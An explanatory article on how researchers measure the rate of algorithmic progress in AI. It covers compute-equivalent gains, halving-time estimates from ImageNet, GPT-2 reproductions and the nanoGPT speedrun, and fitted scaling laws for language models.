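# The rate of algorithmic progress in AI, and whether older methods could match recent results

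## What algorithmic progress is and the two comparisons that test it

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Developers can usually match the best language model of a few years ago with a much smaller training run, because researchers have since found better network designs, training procedures and data. Forecasters fit a yearly rate to this fall and multiply it by the growth of computing power. The rate also bears on older arguments, such as the one between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether AI advances steadily or in jumps.

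Computing power here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. Small laboratory experiments use around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the largest commercial training runs use more than 10²⁵.

### Loss curves and what moves them

The usual yardstick for a language model is its loss, the average error it makes in predicting the next piece of text. Lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as developers spend more compute, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, restate the best-known one, the "Chinchilla" law of 2022:

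L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and which no model can remove. If a developer divides the compute between N and D in the best proportion, the rest of the loss falls as a power of compute. By this formula, halving that remainder takes about 90 times as much compute. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the remainder is a straight line with a gentle downward slope.

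A better method gives a lower line, so a developer can reach the same loss with less compute, or a lower loss with the same compute. A 2026 essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes algorithmic progress as a sideways shift of the curve that relates compute to capability. The essay calls the name a little misleading, because better training data also shifts the curve and most estimates count both. Computer scientists normally rate an algorithm by how its number of steps grows with the size of its input. Anson Ho points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that neural networks are too complicated for that kind of analysis. Researchers therefore measure the shift instead.

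### The compute-equivalent gain

The size of the shift is called the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function f(C) such that the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f(C) is 10, the new method needs a tenth of the compute. The older method is called the reference algorithm, and a gain is meaningful only when the reference algorithm is specified.

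As a toy example of the simplest case, suppose the old method's loss above the floor is A / C^0.1, where A is a constant, and the new method's is 0.794 × A / C^0.1. The two lines are parallel, with the new one about a fifth lower at every compute budget. To match the new method's loss, the old method needs f = (1/0.794)^(1/0.1) = 10 times as much compute. This gain doesn't depend on C, so it is the same for a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP as for one of 10²⁵. Such large multipliers turn up in this field because loss falls so slowly with compute that a modest cut in loss takes much more compute.

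Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain over a chosen starting point. In the toy case, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the old method would need that much to perform as well. The halving time is how long it takes for the training compute needed to reach a fixed performance to fall by half. If that amount falls threefold each year, the halving time is about seven and a half months.

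Now suppose the slopes differ. Both methods have the same loss at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and from there the old method's loss above the floor falls as C^−0.08 and the new method's as C^−0.1. The same algebra gives f(C) = (C/10¹⁵)^0.2, which now depends on C.

| Old method's compute (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs to match it | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
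| 10²⁵ | 10²³ | 100 |

This is a scale-dependent improvement. The new method is worse than the old one on a tiny machine, equally efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a hundred times as efficient at 10²⁵. Between the last two rows of the table, the gain rises tenfold only because developers bought more compute. An observer who tracked the gain year by year would still record rapid algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a steeper example, in which the gain rises from a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 1,000 at 10²⁵.

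Gundlach and colleagues argue that something like this happened in language modelling when the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, replaced the LSTM, the recurrent network that had led the field. Many estimates nevertheless assume parallel lines. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line relating a capability score to the logarithm of training compute. Its main estimate assumes that progress raises the line without changing its slope. An appendix discusses the possibility that the slope changes, but leaves measuring this to future work.

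A change of slope affects effective compute most, because this measure reduces every improvement to one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation built on the concept, acknowledges this problem and adds that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than it extends the range of what AI systems can do. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is an example. Epoch AI notes that it moves the curve to the left without giving the developer of the largest model a better way to use the same budget. *GATE* still uses the concept as a simplification, which seems reasonable for small steps from a known starting point but much less so across decades.

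### Wentworth's question

One could also imagine swapping the algorithms and machines of two different years. In 2020 John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked which of two hypothetical models would perform better. One is a cutting-edge vision or language model from 2000, trained with the amounts of compute and data typical of 2020. The other is a 2020 model, trained with only the compute its training budget would have bought in 2000.

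The question concerns two of the four cells in the table below. The numbers come from the toy curves with different slopes and show the loss above the floor, scaled so that both methods score 1 at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The old machine is represented by 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one by 10²⁵.

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Old method** | What people had at the time: 0.40 | Wentworth's first model: 0.16 |
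| **New method** | Wentworth's second model: 0.32 | What people have now: 0.10 |

In this toy world, the old method on the new machine wins easily, because the machine is 100,000 times as powerful and the gain is only 100. In general, it wins whenever the new machine's advantage in compute is larger than the gain f(C), where C is the new machine's budget. The result can be different elsewhere. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) found that a 2013 version of the chess program Stockfish needed about 32 times as much compute to match a 2021 version, while a good home computer had become only about 8 times as fast. By those figures, the new program on the old machine wins.

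Wentworth gives the second model the compute that a fixed sum of money would have bought in 2000, which is far more than researchers actually used then. Wentworth chose this larger amount to credit the modern side with the insight "spend much more on compute". For the same reason, the old method may use only insights that people already had in 2000. Its parameter count may grow to suit the machine, and engineers may rewrite the code to run at that size, but the algorithm must stay the same.

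That last condition is easy to break. The LSTM dates from 1997, but the version that Gundlach and colleagues trained as their old method used the AdamW optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and GPT-2's tokeniser, both about two decades newer. That is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the network design, but under Wentworth's rule the model would be a hybrid, and its results would overstate what the methods of 2000 could do.

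Data is harder to place in the table. Wentworth's first model gets modern data as well as modern compute, so the "new machine" column covers both. Some of the growth in data came from a larger internet rather than from AI research, but researchers also learned how to filter and mix text, and under a strict reading of the rule, the old method could not use that knowledge.

### How much more, and how much less

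Algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2024 can be measured in two ways. One is how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the results of 2024. The other is how much less compute the 2024 algorithms would need to match the results of 2020. Ho argues that these quantities, which people often treat as the same, may differ even when everyone agrees on the methods and the yardstick, especially if the years are far apart.

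Both answers are 10 with the parallel curves, but they differ with the sloped ones. In the sloped case, the new method needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to match what the old method achieved with 10²⁰, which is 10 times less. The old method needs about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match what the new method achieves with 10²⁵, which is roughly 300 times more. These figures are values of the same function f at different budgets, so someone who reports one of them as "the" rate of progress has chosen a budget, perhaps without noticing.

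The literature contains both conventions. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) take the performance of an improved model trained with compute C, estimate the training compute C′ that the model would need to match it without the improvement, and report C′/C. For example, they credit Toolformer, a small language model taught to use a calculator and a search engine, with a ratio of more than 20, because on some tests it beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues start instead from the compute used by the old method and estimate how far the new method can reduce it.

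Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed measuring both quantities for chess programs and gave invented figures to show how much they might differ. A new program might beat the old one with 1/100 of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. Christiano's explanation is that programmers write for the machines they have, so a modern program contains some improvements that would have helped at any time and others that help only on a large computer. Matching the old result with a new program measures mostly the first kind of improvement, while matching the new result with an old program measures both kinds together.

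### Three versions of the counterfactual claim

"Old methods would have done as well with today's computers" can mean at least three different things.

The strongest claim for older methods is that those from before deep learning would match recent results on today's machines and data. These methods include tables that count word sequences, support vector machines (which sort examples by drawing a boundary between them), decision trees, hand-written rules and search. The claim is true only if an old method, given more computing power and data, can reach the modern result within a budget that somebody can pay.

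A more modest claim is that older neural networks such as the LSTM would have come close to the Transformer, given the same compute and data. Someone can believe this and still think that methods based on word counts could never have matched recent results, because a strong LSTM result is evidence about how one neural network compares with another, not about methods that don't train neural networks.

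In the remaining version of the claim, old methods lose on any real machine but would catch up given an impractically large amount of compute. In the toy example, the old method needs 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But if the old method's curve flattens out above the target, no amount of compute is enough. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined in such cases, or informally as requiring "infinite" compute. For example, a model that counts word sequences and uses only the last four words has no access to the fifth word back, and once its counts are good, more compute can't make up for that.

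Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised the distinction in the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Kosoy asked whether support vector machines could match the best image classifiers with a "not-crazy" advantage in compute, or with any amount of compute on the same training data. Kosoy also asked whether chatbots in the style of Eliza, a 1960s program that used hand-written rules, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm has a range of amounts of compute within which adding more helps, with steeply diminishing returns above it, and that much of the value of a new algorithm is a wider range. If so, an old method can look nearly as good as its successor in small tests and still be unable to compete at modern scale.

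The versions also need different evidence. Somebody can test a claim about affordable budgets by running the old program, but a claim about unaffordable ones rests on extending a fitted curve past every measurement, where small errors in the slope have large effects. If the old method's exponent in the toy example were 0.07 instead of 0.08, the compute it needs to match the new method's performance at 10²⁵ FLOP would rise about sixtyfold.

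## Measuring the rate from a fixed level of performance

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to hold performance fixed and see how far the cost falls. A researcher picks a level of performance, such as a score on a test, and finds the model that reached it with the least training compute at each date. Two dates are enough for a halving time:

halving time in months = months elapsed / log₂(earlier compute / later compute)

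The logarithm is the number of times the compute needed has halved. An eightfold fall is three halvings, so if it took two years, each halving took eight months. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the halving time is 12 / log₂ r months. For example, a rate of 4 times a year gives a halving time of six months.

Unlike statistical models, this method doesn't require fitting one equation to many published models at once. However, it only works with two or more models at nearly the same level of performance and a trustworthy compute figure for each, and these are scarce.

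### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the wave of interest in deep learning, as their fixed level of performance. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained about a dozen later designs, mostly from public code, and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They calculated compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the collection.

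GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same performance. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it took 22 times fewer passes over the training data and half as many operations in each. Since log₂ 44 is 5.46, the compute needed halved 5.46 times in seven years, or once every 15.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Hernandez and Brown report the halving time as 16 months, and estimate that hardware became 11 times as efficient over the same period under Moore's law.

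Some of the 44-fold fall comes from training choices that have little to do with the networks' designs. AlexNet's creators trained it for 90 passes, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the fall would have been 30-fold and the halving time about 17 months. The learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly training adjusts the network at each stage, mattered more. Under the usual schedule, many of the newer networks reached AlexNet's level on the 31st pass, when the schedule cut the learning rate tenfold. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy.

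The choice of level made less difference than Hernandez and Brown had feared. At the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, the halving time was 17 months. The halving time varied much more between tasks. In machine translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a neural network from three years earlier, a halving time of six months. OpenAI also retrained its own player of the video game Dota two months later with a fifth of the compute, a halving time of 25 days. Hernandez and Brown warn that the Dota figure comes from a single research group over a short time and should be considered separately.

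### GPT-2 for $73

A more recent example is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training it took 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips 168 hours and cost about $43,000, at $8 an hour per chip. In January 2026 Karpathy used *nanochat*, his small open-source training program, to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure from 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $73.

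The cost fell 589-fold, usually rounded to 600. That is 9.2 halvings (log₂ 589), or one every 9.1 months, so the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But part of this fall in dollar cost comes from cheaper chips and from code that leaves them idle less often, neither of which reduces the number of operations.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes splits the 600 into four factors. He offers the split as a guess, "something like" the right breakdown, and did not check it in detail. Hans Gundlach, lead author of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, made a separate estimate in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* (2026), starting from an earlier GPT-2 reproduction that cost Karpathy $672 in 2024.

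| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | about 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | no separate figure |
| Better data | 8 | about 3, including fewer repeats of the same text |
| Code optimisation and fuller use of the chips | 2.5 | about 2.25 |
| Product | 600 | about 68 |

The two disagree even about hardware. Byrnes compounds a general trend of 30% a year, while Gundlach compares the rental price and peak speed of the two chips that OpenAI and Karpathy used. Gundlach gets the last factor by dividing out the others. He notes that the prices and the amount of text could easily be wrong by a factor of four, so the true factor might be negligible or fairly large.

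Of the factors in Byrnes's split, only learning algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it by a factor of 5 × 8 = 40 over seven years, a halving time of about 16 months, which is close to the AlexNet figure. As a rough check, GPT-2 had about 1.6 billion parameters and, by Karpathy's account, processed about 100 billion tokens, so estimating its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens gives roughly 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 22 times the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP that *Leaderboard*, nanochat's record of its fastest runs, lists for the $73 run. Gundlach thinks the number of times OpenAI repeated GPT-2's training text could be three times higher or lower, so the reduction could be anywhere from 7-fold to 67-fold. That range includes Byrnes's 40 but is too wide to confirm it.

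Karpathy and other contributors soon cut the January run's time to 2.76 hours on 5 February and 2.02 hours in early March, when a run cost about $48. Nearly all of the March saving came from switching the training text to Nvidia's ClimbMix, after Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success. A few days later, AI agents working independently on a smaller model found changes that also worked on the larger one and cut the time to 1.80 hours. RepoPilot, an automated guide to software projects, lists a time of 1.65 hours on 14 March. At $24 an hour for the machine, a run of that length costs about $40, roughly 1/1,100 of the 2019 cost, which shortens the halving time to a little over eight months.

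Scores near the threshold are noisy. Karpathy ran identical settings seven times with ClimbMix, and three runs fell short of GPT-2's score, though the average was slightly above it.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

A related contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, has a much longer list of records. Competitors train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as they can, again on eight H100 chips. Because the hardware never changes, its price doesn't affect the comparison. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) reports that competitors set nearly 100 records as they cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then cut it to 6.7 seconds in October 2026.

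Without Brunborg's record, the time fell 68-fold over those 29 months, to 39.9 seconds, which is a halving time of 4.8 months. Including that one entry makes the fall 403-fold and shortens the halving time by almost a third, to 3.4 months.

The new method gives the model a lookup table. The machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, go through 37 billion tokens of text and record which token tends to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On passages that recur on the web, such as a speech from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss drops from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19, although most of the overall gain comes from stock phrases. The table does improve the prediction of web text, which is what the contest rewards. It is unclear whether it would save nearly as much compute on a test of reasoning.

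The starting date is also a problem, because the contest began in 2024 with a program modelled on GPT-2, from 2019, so competitors could take up five years of published improvements in a few months. When Gundlach analysed the contest, it had produced a gain of roughly 30-fold, which Gundlach therefore treats as progress since 2019. Spread over seven years, the gain is about 1.6 times a year, a halving time of 17 months. Including a rough factor of 10 for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2 times a year. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks are unlikely to work on larger models.

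### Lines through the cheapest large models

GPT-2 is very weak by current standards. To find the rate for stronger models, the AI researcher Aaron Scher collected published models in 2025 and repeated the procedure at many levels of capability. For each level, he plotted the training compute and release date of each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through the points, whose slope gives the rate. Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach.

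The title of Scher's post gives a rate of 60 times a year, which would be a halving time of two months. Epoch AI's later table of estimates lists a median of 16 times a year across the fits and an overall best guess of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, still puts the range of published estimates at 3 to 60 and cites Scher among its sources. The guess of 20 is the better figure to quote, provided that it is given with its interval, which corresponds to halving times from a year down to just under seven weeks.

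*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a similar direct comparison alongside its main statistical estimate. It sorts models into narrow bands of capability and looks for later models that reached the same band with less compute. The estimated reductions in compute range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable because of a lack of data.

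One can also compare two models trained with the same compute and measure how much better the newer one performs. Epoch AI does this with GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. Epoch AI converts the higher score into a compute saving by using the relation between compute and MMLU score among OpenAI's other GPT models, excluding those that reason at length before answering. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year, which means it halved every five months to a year. Over five years, the low end compounds to a 32-fold saving and the high end to about 3,000-fold, so even this simple comparison leaves the total saving uncertain by a factor of about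 100.

### Amodei's figure and the double-counting objection

People who run AI companies know the compute figures that outsiders have to estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". He started from the figure of 1.68 times a year in a 2020 paper by his team at OpenAI, which is equivalent to the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown reported. He thought progress had probably become much faster since then, and described a steady flow of "compute multipliers" at every leading company, with many of about 1.2, some of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10.

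Byrnes doubts the figure of 4 times a year, which would compound to a factor of about 16,000 over seven years. He thinks Amodei must believe the factor is at least 3,000. Byrnes can attribute only about a factor of 10 to better learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and the correction of one early mistake about how to scale it. Amodei's multipliers also include gains from running models more efficiently on the hardware, and Byrnes suspects that some of these gains are counted twice.

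Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It then doubles the number of chips, but the connections between them become a bottleneck and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers rewrite the code and bring utilisation back to 60%. The company now performs twice as many operations per second as it did at the start, but if it records the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, a forecaster may multiply that by the doubling of compute and conclude that it performs three times as many. Byrnes's other example is a new chip that can calculate with fewer digits. Engineers work out how to train at the lower precision, which cuts the price of a run by a factor of 1.3, but the forecaster's hardware figures already include the chip's higher speed.

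The objection shows how an error could arise, but Byrnes acknowledges that it rests on inference about what Amodei counts. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and allows that better data and methods for handling long texts might account for part of the total. The factor of 3,000 is also open to question. Some readers suggested that Amodei meant 4 times a year now and less in the past. Byrnes rejects this reading, but Amodei did write that the rate had probably sped up. If it had climbed smoothly from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total would be about 800. Amodei's wording also leaves it unclear whether the 4 includes better hardware. If it does, a forecaster should not multiply it by hardware growth.

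### How the method goes wrong

With only a handful of models at each level, one unusual pair can determine the slope. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The formula gives a halving time of 1 / log₂ 5 = 0.43 months, or 13 days, which implies an implausible 5¹²-fold reduction in compute over a year, or about 240 million-fold. The models came from different companies, and a difference in skill, data or priorities between two companies looks like progress over time if the one that needs less compute happens to release its model later. Epoch AI mentions another fit that gave 30,000 times a year. Taking the median over many levels reduces the influence of such cases, but researchers still have to decide which results are too implausible to include.

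Distillation adds a more systematic error, because developers normally report the small model's compute but not that of the large model it learned from. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a compressed version of the 2018 language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took about 3% of the compute, which looks like a 33-fold gain. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, so if BERT took 100 units of compute, the pair took 103. The 33-fold figure is correct for a developer who already has BERT, but a forecaster would be wrong to apply it to one who starts from nothing. The same problem arises when a small model is trained on text written by a larger one.

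Epoch AI notes that some studies have tried to leave out distilled models and still found extremely fast rates, so distillation can't fully explain them. Outsiders can't always tell which models are distilled, because companies seldom describe their training data in full.

Developers can also tune a model to the test by choosing training text that resembles the questions. This raises the score for a given amount of compute, but some of the gain disappears on other tasks. Gundlach suspects a similar effect in reproductions of GPT-2 trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They match GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, with a third to a tenth as many tokens, but this may be because the pages resemble HellaSwag's questions more closely. Epoch AI would lower the fast estimates only slightly to account for such tuning, since newer models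 carry over much of their ability to new tasks, though it has not measured how much.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

All these figures describe catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. For some purposes that is the right quantity. Governments have considered rules that apply only to training runs above a threshold of compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a threshold must come down as dangerous abilities take less compute to reproduce. If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, a 10²² FLOP run will be able to reproduce it in a little over six years. If the requirement falls by a factor of 60 each year, that will take twenty months.

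A company at the frontier wants to know how much better its next model will be for the same budget, and the catch-up rate may be too high or too low for that purpose. It may be too high because followers have help that the leader lacks. They can train on the leader's outputs, and they know from the start that the goal is achievable and roughly what kind of model achieves it. It may be too low because the smallest run that matches GPT-2 uses around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a comparison at that level misses any improvement that helps only at 10²⁵ FLOP.

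Hernandez and Brown saw another reason why catch-up rates might be too low. The method measures progress only after somebody reaches the chosen level, so it leaves out the advances that made that level attainable. The 44-fold figure therefore excludes the gain from AlexNet itself, although earlier image classifiers might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match it, if they could have matched it at all. Hernandez and Brown also suggested that a scaled-up DQN, a 2013 network that learned to play video games, "could easily have needed 1000x or more times as much compute" to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go in 2016. Nobody ran that experiment, and the 1,000 is a guess. But this reasoning led them to think that the 44-fold figure might greatly understate algorithmic progress in image recognition over those seven years, even though most of the researchers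 they spoke to had found it surprisingly high.

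## Fitting a rate to many published models

A comparison at a fixed level of performance uses only the few models near that level, and the result can depend on which level the researcher picks. Hernandez and Brown found similar rates at the two levels they used. But Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who studied the same image-recognition test in 2022, found that the choice could change the rate by around a factor of ten. Epoch AI explains in its summary of their paper that algorithms look unimportant when the level is easy, because extra compute soon brings early models up to it. If the level is hard, early models might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it, so algorithms seem to account for almost all of the progress.

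Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted one equation to about a hundred published image classifiers. The equation relates performance to compute, data and date, and the rate of algorithmic progress comes from the date terms. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this kind of estimate to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists can't trace to more capital or labour. Algorithmic progress is likewise the part of the improvement in models that more compute doesn't explain, so any error in the assumed effect of compute also causes an error in the estimate.

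### The augmented scaling law

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 400 models from around 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. About 230 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023, had the required publication date, parameter count, training text size, and score on one of three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). The scores are perplexities, which equal e^L, where L is the loss.

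The equation is the Chinchilla scaling law with two additions:

L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀)))^β

- L, N and D are the loss, parameters and training tokens, as before, and E is the irreducible loss.
- A and B set the size of the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data.
- α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow.
- Y is the publication date in years, and Y₀ is a reference date.
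- g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

The additions are the two exponential factors. If g_D is 0.9, a model published a year later gets as much out of its text as an earlier model would from e^0.9, or about 2.5, times as much. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D for a fixed amount of real compute. The halving time in years is therefore

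ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Ho and colleagues published the coefficients needed to calculate the halving time. For parameters, they estimate α at 0.068 and the yearly shrinkage of the error term, which is α × g_N, at 0.004, so g_N = 0.06. For data, β is 0.040 and the yearly shrinkage is 0.036, so g_D = 0.90. The sum is 0.96, which gives a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published median is 8.4 months, and a small difference is expected because the coefficients are rounded and the median comes from repeated fits.

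These estimates don't reliably show how much of the progress came from better use of data and how much from better use of parameters. At face value, nearly all of it came from data, but neither growth rate is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to many random resamplings of the dataset, one rate came out low whenever the other came out high, and only their sum was fairly stable. Anson Ho, the first author, later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data to parameters.

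### Choosing among ninety versions

Ho and colleagues had no theory that specified the exact form of the equation, so they tried around 90 versions and compared them by leave-one-out cross-validation. For each version, they fit the equation to all the models except one, predicted the loss of the missing model, and repeated this until every model had been left out once. The version they chose lets A and B differ between the three test collections but uses the same exponents and rates for all of them. It also sets E to zero, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in loss among the left-out models.

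Another version predicted slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486, but needed two more parameters and didn't give a single rate. Versions in which the exponents changed over time did nearly as well. In those versions, algorithmic progress alters the slope of the scaling curve, so the gain depends on the compute budget. The data therefore don't show whether progress moved the curve sideways or made it steeper, and the halving time of eight months depends on the assumption that the curve moved sideways.

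Several other changes have little effect on the result. Adding an irreducible loss gives 8.8 months, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper gives 8.1. The result is less robust to how the researchers count training text. If D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats, the median drops to 3.5 months, with an interval from 1.4 to 21. That version leaves out about 90 models whose number of passes over the training data is unknown. If Ho and colleagues assume that those models made one pass, the median returns to 9.1 months.

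Changes in how researchers run the tests could also cause errors. In the fitted equation, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. In one earlier experiment, splitting text into word fragments instead of whole words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by around 30%, which would count as more than three years of progress. Ho and colleagues tested for this by adding a term for vocabulary size and got 8.0 months, probably because most models tested on the same collection split the text in similar ways. They also estimate that letting models use more preceding text, known as longer context, might have reduced loss by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. One could reasonably count longer context as algorithmic progress too.

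### Two published intervals and a bug

The preprint gives a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, rounded to 5 to 14 in its abstract. In the version published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues keep the headline estimate of about eight months but widen the interval in the abstract to between 2 and 22 months. In the body, they report a median of 6.1 months for the preferred equation, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the estimates from all the equations shown gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. The wide interval in the abstract evidently comes from these pooled estimates, though Ho and colleagues call it a 90% interval in the abstract and a 95% interval in the body.

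Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, later found a bug in the code. Ho reports that the bug made little difference to the numbers, and that the wider interval comes from updated data. Epoch AI now lists the estimate as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64. The ends of that interval correspond to halving times of about 22 months and two months. The difference between them can become enormous when the rates are compounded over several years.

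The central estimate is also hard to check when compounded over several years. Ho and colleagues calculate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. They observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their dataset. They don't find this surprising, since few early researchers could have trained a model with enough compute to show such a gain, but they warn against assuming that modern methods could reduce the compute needed to train a large model by that much.

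### Dividing the credit

Both teams also used their equations to divide past improvement among its causes. Because the equations aren't simple sums, the contribution of compute depends on how good the algorithms already are. The teams therefore used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit for a joint result. They took an old model and a new one and switched each input (compute, data, date) from its old value to its new one, in every possible order. An input's credit is the average improvement in predicted performance from switching it.

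For image recognition, Epoch AI attributes roughly 45% of progress to compute, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. For language models, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. Algorithms account for about 41% of the gain from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the gain from an early Transformer of 2018 to GPT-3.

Algorithms' share of total progress fell because developers sharply increased their spending on compute around 2018. The same yearly improvement in algorithms became a smaller part of a larger total, so the falling share does not mean that algorithmic research slowed.

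### Compute and the calendar

In almost any set of published models, the newer ones are also larger. Ho and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work because it makes the effects of more compute hard to separate from those of better algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the most compute-intensive models at about 5x per year.

To see the difficulty, suppose that developers use ten times as much compute each year and that a capability score rises by one point each year. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth half a point, algorithms must supply the other half, which is as much as another tenfold increase would. The rate of algorithmic progress is then 10 times a year. But other values fit the same data exactly:

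| Points from ten times as much compute | Points left for algorithms each year | Implied algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 times a year |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 times a year |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1,000 times a year |

Only models that are off the trend, such as an unusually large early model or a small recent one, can help choose between the rows. There are few large early models, and small recent ones may perform well because of distillation.

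One way round this is to measure the effect of compute within a family of models that a developer trained with the same algorithms and data but at different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes this approach. It combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then relates the score S to training compute C:

S = k ln C + b

Here k is the effect of compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averages 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

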